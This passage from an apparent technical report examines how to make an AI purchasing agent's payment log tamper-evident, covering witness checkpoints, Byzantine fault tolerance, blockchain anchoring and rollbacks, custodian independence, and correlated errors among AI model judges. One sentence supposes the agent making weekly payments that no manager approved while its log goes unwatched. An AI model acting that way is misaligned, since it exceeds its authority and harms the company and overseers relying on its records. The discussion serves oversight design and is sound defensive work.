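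The purchasing company could easily make the same mistakes. If its engineers test new logging software with the real signing key, they will produce checkpoints that conflict with the real log, and the company will have trouble proving it wasn't cheating. It should test with a separate key and use software that refuses to run if another program is writing to the same log. Ayer recommends such a safeguard and simple file storage instead of a database. He also advises operators to store a signed checkpoint that covers an entry before they issue a receipt for it. He estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

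Software bugs can also end a log. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records that IPng retired one of its logs in September 2025 after a bug put incorrect data in its tree at two of more than four million entries.

### One flipped bit

Hardware can do the same damage. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, and computed their root. It didn't match the root that the log had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how he traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. He computed the correct hash of that entry and flipped the hash's bits one at a time, until flipping a single bit in the first byte gave the hash in the log's tree.

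DigiCert could not repair this. It could keep the signed root only by finding a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which is impractical for the same reason that forging an entry is. It could correct the hash only by signing a second root for the same number of entries, as a dishonest log operator would. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July, three weeks after the discovery. Google's monitoring had also detected the fault, and O'Brien stressed that there was no evidence that DigiCert was to blame. The cause may have been faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

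Websites kept working because each certificate carries receipts from more than one log. An AI system usually has no second log to fall back on. If a bit flipped in the purchasing log, custodians' copies would show that entry 5 still reads 4,800, but the signed root would remain wrong. The company would then have to close the log, explain the fault to everyone who relies on it, and start a new one.

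The monitors found the fault by hashing the entries, which witnesses don't do. Someone with access to the purchasing log's entries therefore has to recompute its root regularly, even if witnesses sign it.

### Evidence that nobody looks at

Monitors can have faults too. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared six services that search certificate logs for website owners, and found 14 potential faults in their design or software. The researchers ran a 52-day trial on 4,000 randomly chosen domains in early 2020, followed by further experiments. They pooled the certificates that the services returned for each domain, then looked for any that a particular service had missed.

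One service treated capital and small letters as different. An attacker could have obtained a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers would treat as www.facebook.com. A search for the address in small letters would have missed the certificate, even though it would have been correctly sealed in the log, where anyone could read it. In earlier studies that Sun and colleagues cite, services missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates.

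Even a company that specialises in internet security can miss what a log contains. A certificate authority issued unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service that helps computers find websites. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them there. Dahlberg cites the case as evidence that configuring a monitor properly is not always easy, although Certificate Transparency depends on someone doing so.

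Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody ever restores. Seven witnesses could sign every checkpoint of the purchasing log for a year while the agent made a payment each week that no manager had approved. Managers are most likely to recognise a false approval, so the company could regularly send each of them a list of the approvals recorded in their name. The auditor could match payments against the bank's records. Both checks should start from a recent checkpoint signed by at least five witnesses, so that they cover the same log.

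They should also check their search tools the way Sun and colleagues did. If the auditor and the regulator each search the log for payments over 1,000 euros, using software from different suppliers, and only one finds entry 5, the log may be intact and one of the search tools faulty.

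## Letting a majority settle which record is right

When an auditor and a regulator find that they have different versions of a log, somebody has to decide which one counts. One honest party with an old checkpoint is enough to detect the difference, but deciding between the versions requires a rule that everyone accepts. If that rule is a vote, most of the voters have to be honest.

### One honest copy can prove a change

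Suppose the company changes entry 5 to 480, signs a new checkpoint, and persuades six of its seven custodians to replace their copies. The seventh still has the original entry and the checkpoint from the day of the payment. The other six can outvote it, but the two checkpoints still show that the company signed different roots for a log of eight entries.

IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), an internet draft on logs for AI agents, relies on this kind of proof. It does not use a consensus protocol, a procedure that lets several machines agree on one record even if some fail or send false information. Under the draft, a rewritten log goes undetected only if every witness colludes.

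The proof fails if the old checkpoint isn't good evidence of an earlier log. A witness that has lost its stored checkpoints, or that sees the log under a new name, has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. Its first signature therefore shows only that the company signed that checkpoint. Readers also need to get the company's public key from outside the file they are checking, because a forger could invent a log, sign it with a new key and include that key in the file. Two outside reviewers of the draft's checking program each found a case where it made this mistake.

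If a log conflicts with a checkpoint that a witness signed, the verdict under the draft is "diverged". The auditor then knows that two versions exist, but the company's accountants still need one amount for the books. The parties could agree in advance that the version with the earliest checkpoint stands, leave the decision to a court, or vote.

Some kind of vote is hard to avoid when several organisations write to the same log. If the company, the supplier and the bank all add entries, they need a way to settle which came first. Zhang's design for agents on personal computers avoids the problem by having a single program order every action. Zhang leaves logs with several writers, which would need consensus, to future work.

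### Agreement among parties who may lie

Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, after a story that Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), told about an army camped around a city. The generals communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. One general sends the others an order, and a solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal generals who receive an order obey the same one.
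- If the sender is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Three generals can't meet both conditions if one is a traitor and their messages are unsigned. The same is true of a company, an auditor and a regulator. Suppose the company tells the auditor that a payment was 4,800 euros, but the regulator says the company told it 480. Either the company or the regulator is lying, and the auditor can't tell which. If the company is honest, the second condition requires the auditor to accept 4,800, so the auditor must always take the company's word when the reports conflict like this. The same reasoning applies to the regulator. A dishonest company can therefore tell the auditor 4,800 and the regulator 480, and each will believe the figure it was given.

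Adding a fourth party, such as the bank, solves the problem. Each of the three receivers tells the other two the amount it heard from the company, then takes the majority of the three amounts. If the regulator lies, the auditor and the bank each still have two correct amounts and one false one. If the company lies, the three receivers are honest and all have the same three amounts, so they reach the same result. Lamport and colleagues prove that without signatures, tolerating f dishonest parties requires at least 3f + 1 parties in total.

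Signatures remove this limit. The auditor and the regulator can show each other the company's signed statements, see that they conflict, and apply a rule they chose beforehand, such as accepting neither. Lamport and colleagues give a method with signed messages that works for any number of dishonest participants, but it assumes that every message arrives and that a receiver can tell when no more are coming. On the internet, a custodian that doesn't answer may be dishonest or just have a slow connection, and waiting for a fixed time can't reliably show which.

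### Why two faults require seven members

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for networks where messages can take any length of time. Let n be the number of members and f the number that may be faulty, whether they lie or crash. The protocol needs n to be at least 3f + 1, even though members sign their messages, because signatures can expose lies but can't make a silent member respond.

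- The members must be able to proceed after n − f replies, since f members may never answer.
- The silent members may be honest ones with a broken connection, in which case all f faulty members are among those who replied.
- That leaves n − 2f honest replies, and they have to outnumber the f faulty ones.
- So n − 2f must be greater than f, which means that n must be greater than 3f.

With two faulty members, the smallest group that works is seven.

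| | Six members | Seven members |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to wait for | 4 | 5 |
| Faulty replies among them, at worst | 2 | 2 |
| Honest replies among them, at worst | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the seven custodians use this protocol to add entry 5. One of them is the leader.

1. The company sends the entry to the leader.
2. The leader assigns it the number 5 and proposes it to the other six.
3. Each member that accepts the proposal announces this to all the others. A member moves on when it knows that five members, including the leader, support the same content for number 5.
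4. It then announces that it is ready to commit, and adds the entry to its copy once five members have announced the same.
5. Each member reports the result to the company, which waits for three matching reports, because at most two can be false.

Any two groups of five custodians out of seven share at least three members, and at least one of those three is honest. An honest member never supports two different contents for one number from the same leader, so 4,800 and 480 can't both get five supporters. If the leader stalls or cheats, the others replace it. If an honest member has already committed an entry as number 5, the second round of announcements prevents the new leader from giving that number to another entry.

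This doesn't have to be slow. Castro and Liskov ran a shared file service on their protocol, and it was 3% slower than the standard service on a single machine.

The guarantee no longer holds once more than f members are faulty. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) shows how two faulty machines out of four can make the two honest ones commit different requests. Three dishonest custodians out of seven could do the same. If a network fault splits the four honest custodians into two pairs, the three dishonest ones can join each pair in turn. Each group then has the five members needed to commit, so one pair commits 4,800 and the other 480.

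### Seven members can agree on a false entry

The protocol makes honest members store the same entries in the same order but, like plain copying, doesn't check whether the entries are true. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that agreement only ensures that all the processors use the same ones. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty user can write garbage to a shared file. They suggest controlling who may write, which doesn't help when the company is the writer.

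Lamport and colleagues recommend taking important inputs from several separate sources, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. For the purchasing log, the bank's record of the payment is one such source.

### Hardware that prevents double statements

The liars above succeed by making different statements to different members. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which members A, B and C decide by majority and only A is dishonest. A proposes one entry to B and another to C, and votes for both. B and C each see two votes out of three for the entry they received, so they accept different entries.

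A trusted component in each member's machine can stop this. It certifies each outgoing statement with the next number from a counter that only goes up, so no two statements share a number. The other members refuse to skip any number. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) works through a case in which a dishonest leader makes two conflicting statements, which its counter numbers 47 and 55. A member that doesn't receive number 47 stops at 46, while one that has both statements sees the contradiction and ignores the leader from then on. No two honest members end up accepting different statements.

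The honest members then only have to outnumber the faulty ones, so 2f + 1 members are enough.

| Members | Faulty members tolerated without trusted hardware | Faulty members tolerated with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |

Chun and colleagues use a small trusted log instead of a counter. Software can add values to the log and look them up, but the log has no command for replacing them. A file service ran about 4% slower on their protocol than on Castro and Liskov's, and 24% slower than on a single ordinary server. They also designed a more cautious version that, with seven members, works normally if up to two are faulty. If three or four are faulty, it may stop, but it won't accept two conflicting histories. That would suit a log meant as evidence, since a gap in service does less harm than two valid versions of entry 5.

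Researchers disagree about whether the smaller group is worth using. Gupta and colleagues object that readers may not get an answer. With seven members and three faults, four members can commit an entry, but three of those four may be faulty and not reply. An auditor who needs four matching replies might then receive only one. Bessani and colleagues answer that protocols without trusted hardware have the same weakness whenever readers need more replies than usual, and that designers can fix it without adding members.

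A more serious objection for the purchasing log is that each custodian keeps its machine in its own building. Chun and colleagues distinguish a bank that owns all its servers and fears hackers from a group in which an owner may be malicious. The custodians are like the second case, so they all have to trust whoever made or installed the hardware, and the hardware has to resist tampering by its own owner.

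Recent attacks suggest that common processors don't offer that resistance. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, which defeats the protected areas in the latest chips from all three major makers. The attack takes three minutes and requires the attacker to put a small device between a memory chip and its slot and to control the operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges the research, but SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, because both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of the protection. According to Schneier on Security, however, these protected areas are supposed to withstand physical access.

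The researchers used the attack to extract the keys a chip uses to prove that it is genuine. A custodian with such a key could imitate the trusted component and certify two statements with the same number. If the group had lowered its requirement from five members to four because it relied on the counters, that custodian could get three honest members to accept 4,800 and the other three to accept 480. The custodians should therefore use trusted hardware as extra protection against intruders and keep the requirement at five.

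### Open blockchains

All these protocols need a fixed list of members. If anyone could join, one person could register a thousand members and win every vote. Open blockchains such as Bitcoin have no such list, so they give influence in proportion to a resource that costs money, such as computing power.

In Bitcoin, a majority is measured in computing power. Participants called miners collect transactions into blocks, which form a hash chain. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that gives the block's hash a rare form, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Everyone accepts the chain that took the most work. To change an old transaction, an attacker has to redo the work for that block and all the later ones, and overtake the honest miners, who keep adding blocks. An attacker can count on succeeding only with more than half of the total computing power.

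Ethereum worked the same way until 2022, when it switched to voting by stake. Validators deposit coins for the right to vote on blocks, and they lose part of their deposit if they sign conflicting blocks. A block becomes final only after validators with two thirds of the stake approve it.

### Anchoring a log in a blockchain

The purchasing company can benefit from a blockchain without putting its whole log on one, by including the log's root in an ordinary transaction. Engineers call this anchoring. Maniatis and Baker (2003), in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, point out that a log keeper who publishes such a digest commits to the contents and order of the whole log.

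Anchoring adds a public date that doesn't depend on the company's keys or on trusting a single timestamping service. Suppose the seventh custodian produces the old checkpoint, and the company claims that a thief stole its signing key last week and forged it. If that checkpoint's root has been in a Bitcoin block since the evening of the payment, the company's claim must be false.

Like timestamping services, however, miners and validators don't check whether a new root extends the old one, so the company could anchor two conflicting logs on the same evening. To stop it from showing each reader a different log, its contracts should name the one blockchain account it anchors from and make every root from that account binding. The auditor and the regulator would then each find both roots.

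### Ethereum overrides a theft

The members of a network can also agree to change what they agreed on before. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. According to Fortune (2016), the transactions were irreversible despite the exploit, and no authority could return the money. A group of friendly hackers recovered part of it by similar means.

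Ethereum's developers then proposed a software change that would take the money back. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no decision was the right one and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make it, so the foundation turned to the community. On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether from contracts controlled by the attacker and the friendly hackers into one that let investors withdraw their share. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners adopted the change.

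The change left the old blocks as they were, although Fortune called it a full rollback that essentially rewrote the ledger. According to *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the change, it left Ethereum's technical rules alone and only transferred balances, starting at block 1,920,000. That block and the next nine had to include the text "dao-hard-fork". Anyone who reads the chain today can find both the theft and the point at which the majority overrode its result.

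A minority refused the change and used an option in the new software to stay on the old chain, which continued as Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the money on that chain. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) confirmed that everyone who had held ether before the split now had coins on both chains. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence calls the blockchain "absolute truth", but both chains record the theft. The dispute is about who should own the money now, and a vote can reasonably settle that. The seven custodians could likewise vote to treat a payment as void, but their vote wouldn't change how much left the company's account.

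### Cronos discards two hours

In August 2026, the validators of Cronos, a blockchain associated with the exchange Crypto.com, went further and removed part of its history. An attacker had pushed up the price of a thinly traded token about a hundredfold, then used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service on Cronos. The Cronos team noticed about 36 minutes later. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that the validators halted the network and returned it to the last block before the attack. They discarded 10,961 blocks, or one hour and 54 minutes of history, including transactions unrelated to the attack.

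The rollback reversed about $111.2 million of the borrowing. Another $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, and the validators couldn't change those networks' records. Cronos said the decision was hard because users expect a chain to be final, but that restarting without the rollback would have left the borrowed assets with the attacker. A week later, Cronos was still helping exchanges and other services reconcile their records with the new history.

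Coordinating the rollback was relatively easy. Cronos has 33 validators, who serve by invitation, according to Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind*. Protos also describes an earlier reversal in March 2025, when Cronos recreated 70 billion coins it had "permanently" destroyed in 2021. The change passed despite heavy opposition, in a vote where Crypto.com and its affiliated validators had majority power.

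If the company had anchored its log's root in Ethereum before the 2016 change, the transaction would still be on both chains, but a transaction made on Cronos during the discarded two hours would be gone. The company could anchor the same root again, but the later date would not prove that the log existed on the day of the payment. A company that relies on anchoring should choose a network whose history no small group can reverse, and should also keep ordinary signed checkpoints.

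### When to rely on votes, checkpoints or blockchains

LOCKSS's designers prefer agreement among holders because it needs only several copies of the content. A central store of correct hashes gives an attacker a single target, and a signing key has to remain secret for as long as anyone relies on its signatures. Over 50 years, an archive has to expect that somebody will steal a key or break the signature method. That person could then sign a false checkpoint with an old date. Voting among holders doesn't depend on a secret key, but it works only if most copies are good at any given time and an attacker can't change copies faster than the polls detect the changes.

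That condition can also fail over long periods. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues argue in *Tiered Fault Tolerance for Long-Term Integrity* that a long-lived service will eventually exceed any fixed limit on the number of faulty members, and that it then loses correctness. LOCKSS's slow, cautious repairs reduce this danger.

Designers of transparency logs prefer signed checkpoints because a majority can't overrule them. Checkpoints protect the record if at least one honest party saved one before anyone changed the record, and if the signing key was safe when the company signed that checkpoint. *The Agent Record* limits the damage from a stolen key by requiring the company to log every change or cancellation of a key. Readers can then tell whether a signature came before or after the cancellation. But nobody can distinguish the thief's signatures from the company's if they were made between the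 theft and the cancellation.

Blockchain proponents object that both arrangements depend on permanent parties, such as a company with a key or a list of custodians whom someone can bribe or sue. An open network has no such parties, which is an advantage if many independent participants share the computing power or stake and would find it hard to act together. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) attributes Bitcoin's and Ethereum's resistance to rewinding to this difficulty rather than to any mathematical barrier. The DAO case shows that even a large open network can coordinate a change within weeks if enough participants want it.

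For the purchasing log, signed checkpoints are the best basis for detecting changes, because the company signs its log, a dispute is likely to arise within a few years, and seven custodians are few enough to collude. Anchoring is useful as a second source for the date. The custodians may still need to vote, for example on which amount the accountants should use while investigators question the bank. They should record the result as a ninth entry that names who voted for and against it, and each keep entry 5 as they received it.

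## How independent the custodians must be

Votes and saved checkpoints work only if the custodians fail independently. If one software flaw or one owner can corrupt all seven, their agreement is little better as evidence than a single custodian's report.

### One shared cause can outweigh seven custodians

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of subverting each of seven custodians, which means gaining control of what that custodian stores and shows to others. If these events are independent, the probability of subverting exactly k custodians is C(7, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(7 − k), where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k custodians out of seven. The probabilities for four, five, six and seven custodians add up to 0.019%, so the attacker gains a majority about once in 5,200 cases.

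If there is also a 1% chance that a single problem, such as a flaw in software they all run, compromises all seven custodians at once, the risk of a false majority becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00019, or about 1.02%. That is more than fifty times higher, and adding custodians hardly reduces the risk.

| Custodians | Attacker gains a majority, separate causes only | With a 1% shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
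| 3 | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 7 | 0.019% | 1.02% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

A shared cause of failure does even more damage to an arrangement that needs only one honest party, such as saved checkpoints. The attacker then has to subvert all seven parties. If each can be subverted independently, the probability of that is 0.05^7, or less than one in a billion. With the shared flaw, it is about 1% again.

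### An effective number of custodians

Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent sources a group of n related ones is worth:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n - 1) × r)
```

Here r is the average correlation between the failures of each pair of custodians. It is 0 if custodians fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to fall from its expected value. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, and the effective number is the number of independent sources that would give the same variance.

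Seven custodians with an r of 0.25 count as 7 / 2.5, or 2.8, independent custodians. A hundred would count as 3.9, and no number of them could count as more than four, because the formula never exceeds 1 / r.

The formula is a poor guide to rare disasters. In the example with the 1% shared flaw, r is about 0.16, so the seven custodians count as 3.6 independent ones. Four independent custodians with the same individual risk would all fall together about once in 80,000 cases, while these seven all fall together once in 100.

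An average correlation also doesn't show which custodians fail together. Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of subverting each cloud host, and that subverting a host gives the attacker control of every custodian on it. In one arrangement, four custodians share a host and the other three have one each. In another, three custodians share one host, three share a second, and the last has its own. In both arrangements, six of the 21 pairs always fail together, so both have an r of 0.29 and an effective number of 2.6. But the attacker gains a majority 5% of the time in the first and 0.7% of the time in the second.

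There is also no good way to measure r for custodians, because few of them are ever caught altering a log. Counting the largest number of custodians that any one cause could affect is more practical. With seven custodians, that number should be at most two, since three dishonest ones can make the honest ones commit different entries. The company therefore needs at least four different hosts, four administrators, and so on for every other cause.

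### Separately written programs that failed together

Separate organisations can still make the same mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. The method assumes that independently written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

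The researchers gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

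Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 cases of two or more programs failing together, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. One concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped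 to correct.

They also warn against reading too much into the result. It concerns one small program and shows that voting may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that voting is useless. A repetition with AI supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several vendors, working in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs computed the wrong kind of circle around three points.

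Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three deciding by majority failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a group, but not those that two of the three shared.

The custodians could have the same trouble with software that reads the purchasing log. If a German supplier writes 4,800 euros as "4.800", several separately written programs might read it as less than five euros. The company should test every custodian's program on the same awkward and deliberately altered logs, and look for faults that more than one program misses.

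### Correlated faults in long-term storage

Copies can also share physical and human causes of failure. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) cites a six-month record of faults in 368 disk drives at Berkeley, in which one power cut caused 22% of all machine restarts. It also describes a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. A second site across the river took over as planned, but it eventually stopped running because staff could not get through the chaos in the streets to attend to it.

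Their model shows how much such links matter. With two copies, data are lost if the second copy fails before anyone has repaired the first. When most faults are hidden until someone checks, the average time until loss is roughly:

```
time until loss = a × L² / D
```

L is the average time before a copy develops a hidden fault, D is the average time it takes to find and repair one, and a is a correlation factor. The factor equals 1 if faults are independent and is smaller if one fault makes another more likely. Baker and colleagues use 280,000 hours for L, based on a commercial disk.

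| Arrangement of two copies | Chance of losing the data within 50 years |
|---|---|
| No checks, independent faults | 79% |
| Three checks a year, independent faults | 0.8% |
| Three checks a year, a = 0.1 | 7.8% |

Regular checks therefore reduce the risk about a hundredfold in this example, but a moderate correlation between faults raises it tenfold. Correlation also makes further copies less useful. In a simpler version of the model, where people notice faults at once and repair them in 20 minutes, each extra copy multiplies the expected lifetime by about four million if faults are independent, but by only about ten at the strongest correlation Baker and colleagues consider.

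These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The value of 0.1 comes from earlier work on disk arrays, and Baker and colleagues say the true factor could vary by several orders of magnitude. Evidence is also hard to get because archives rarely publish their failures. Baker and colleagues mention rumours that administrators' errors destroyed data across all the copies at large repositories, which would not report the incidents publicly.

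This lack of data affects advice on how many copies to keep. The LOCKSS team used to say that its own system needed about seven. Rosenthal explained on DSHR's Blog (2010) that this figure came from experience rather than data, and that people kept quoting it as a firm number for systems in general.

### Seven shared causes and how to test for them

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers do not rely on redundancy alone. They also look for causes that could make several parts fail together, and they change the design to remove those causes. The company can do the same by listing the custodians that each of the following causes could affect and checking that no cause could affect more than two.

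Custodians will find it hard to avoid sharing software. CLOCKSS's 12 computers all install LOCKSS's security updates automatically within 24 hours. CLOCKSS acknowledges that the person who builds the updates could insert malicious code, and that it is hard to see how to prevent this in advance. LOCKSS's designers assumed that a single flaw might let an attacker take over a third of all libraries. The test of custodians' independence is how many copies one update can reach before anyone has had time to inspect it. Custodians who can't obtain different programs can at least install updates on different days, as CLOCKSS's computers do with parts of their operating system.

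**Cloud host.** Two custodians may rent from different resellers whose servers belong to the same provider. Each custodian should state who owns the machines, which region they are in, and where it keeps its backups. The company can then count how many copies would remain if that provider closed its customers' accounts or restored last month's data.

**Owner or paymaster.** Company registers show whether two custodians have the same parent company. Sources of income are harder to check, so each custodian should state what share of its revenue comes from the company whose log it holds, and whether it could afford to lose the contract. If the purchasing company pays all seven custodians and can dismiss any of them at short notice, it is a shared cause for all seven, even if each is honest today.

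A court may order every custodian within its jurisdiction to delete or withhold an entry. The risk depends on how many copies one order could reach, whether through a custodian's own location, its parent company or its cloud host. A custodian in Canada that rents storage from an American provider may have to deal with courts in both countries.

**Administrator.** Baker and colleagues warn that if one group administers every copy, a single human error can damage them all. Each custodian should list everyone who can change its copy, including outside contractors and whoever can reset the administrators' passwords. No name should be on more than two lists. At CLOCKSS, LOCKSS staff have administrative access to each new computer until they trust the host institution's staff to run it. When CLOCKSS described this arrangement, they had given up that access on seven of the 11 computers outside Stanford.

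A custodian that falls behind may catch up by copying another custodian's log, so each custodian should record when and from whom it received each entry.

**Invented identities.** Seven names may belong to one party, which is known as a Sybil attack. The heavy computations that LOCKSS requires won't stop a rich attacker, but a closed group can check who registered each organisation, signs its contracts and answers its telephone. The auditor or the regulator should do the checking and choose some of the custodians, because the company might be behind the false names. Technical signs can help too, since custodians that always go offline in the same minute may be using the same machine.

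Passing all seven tests does not prove independence, because an attacker may combine methods. One who bribes an administrator and exploits a software flaw could gain control of two custodians through each, which is enough for a majority.

### Copies made from one copy

Editors of ancient texts have long had a rule for the problem of sources. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand, and a work may survive in dozens of manuscripts that disagree. An editor does not simply count them. If six manuscripts all descend from a seventh that still exists, the editor sets the six aside, because their agreement adds nothing to what the seventh already shows. If their common source is lost, the six together count as one witness to what it contained. ("Witness" here is the editors' word for any source of the text.)

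Editors of hand-copied texts work out who copied from whom mainly through shared mistakes. Two scribes can both write the correct word because they had good sources, but they are unlikely to skip the same line by chance. Shared mistakes in custodians' logs can reveal a common source in the same way. If two copies omit or duplicate the same entry and the other five don't, one custodian probably copied from the other, even if their receipt records indicate otherwise.

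The number of independent witnesses among the purchasing log's seven custodians depends on what is in dispute. All seven received entry 5 from the company, so they count as one witness to whether the agent really paid 4,800 euros. If each received the entry directly on the day of the payment, they can count as seven witnesses to what the company's log contained that day. A custodian that joined a month later and copied the old entries from another custodian adds no evidence about that first month. Maniatis and colleagues set the same condition for journals, treating agreement as good evidence when many libraries have obtained the content independently.

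### AI models as checkers

Deciding whether a manager's message really approved a payment requires judgement, unlike comparing hashes. A custodian or auditor with millions of entries may want to give this task to several AI models, hoping they will correct each other. Recent measurements suggest that this helps less than one would expect from the number of models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

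Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula for the effective number to AI judges that picked the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same calculation for a panel that checked labels for online shops.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
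| 3 leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading and 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations of models and settings (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies made no clear difference among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested. It helped somewhat in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Using a different kind of system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

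A higher effective number does not guarantee better decisions. The mixed panel of 11 judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority decision was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. Hossain and colleagues also altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together more often. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

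None of these experiments used logs, so an auditor should test the models on the actual task. About 100 entries with known answers, including some false approvals, would show how often the models misjudge the same entries. The auditor should also avoid using the model that runs the purchasing agent, because Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes and can overrate models from the same developer in particular.

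### What agreement proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact account of what the custodians' agreement is worth:

```
odds after = odds before × P(agree | unchanged) / P(agree | changed)
```

"Odds" here means the odds that the entry is unchanged. P(agree | unchanged) is the probability that the custodians would all agree with the company's log if nobody had changed the entry, and P(agree | changed) is the probability that they would all agree with it if somebody had.

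Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has changed entry 5 since the day of the payment. The odds are then 9 to 1 that it is unchanged. The auditor asks all seven custodians, and each shows the same amount as the company. The auditor would expect this if nobody had changed the entry, so P(agree | unchanged) is close to 1. The conclusion depends on P(agree | changed), the probability that all seven would match the company even if someone had changed the entry.

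| Chance that all seven would still agree after a change | Remaining chance that someone changed the entry |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 0.05^7 (seven separate 5% chances) | Less than 1 in 10 billion |

If the custodians' copies update automatically from the company's log, all seven will show 480 after someone changes the entry to 480, so the auditor learns nothing from their agreement. Agreement raises confidence in the record only to the extent that changing it would have caused disagreement.

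The auditor can also apply the rule to one custodian at a time. If the first had a 5% chance of going along with a change, its agreement multiplies the odds by 20, from 9 to 180. Agreement from a second custodian with an independent 5% chance raises them to 3,600. But if the second took its copy from the first after the supposed change, it was bound to agree, so the odds stay at 180, consistent with the manuscript editors' rule.

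Any shared influence on the custodians limits how much their agreement can prove. If there is a 1% chance that one party controls every custodian, unanimous agreement can multiply the odds that the log is unaltered by at most 100, even with a thousand custodians. The auditor should estimate this chance assuming that somebody changed the log. Collusion is more likely in that case than in general, because a company that intends to change a logged payment has good reason to gain control of the custodians first.

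These probabilities are mostly guesses, though they are useful for comparing arrangements. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an AI panel and found that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes, so their unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. An auditor can get some evidence about custodians by planting a changed entry and seeing who reports it. This would expose custodians who never compare their copies, but custodians colluding with the company could report the planted change and still conceal real changes.

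## What laws and standards ask of AI system logs

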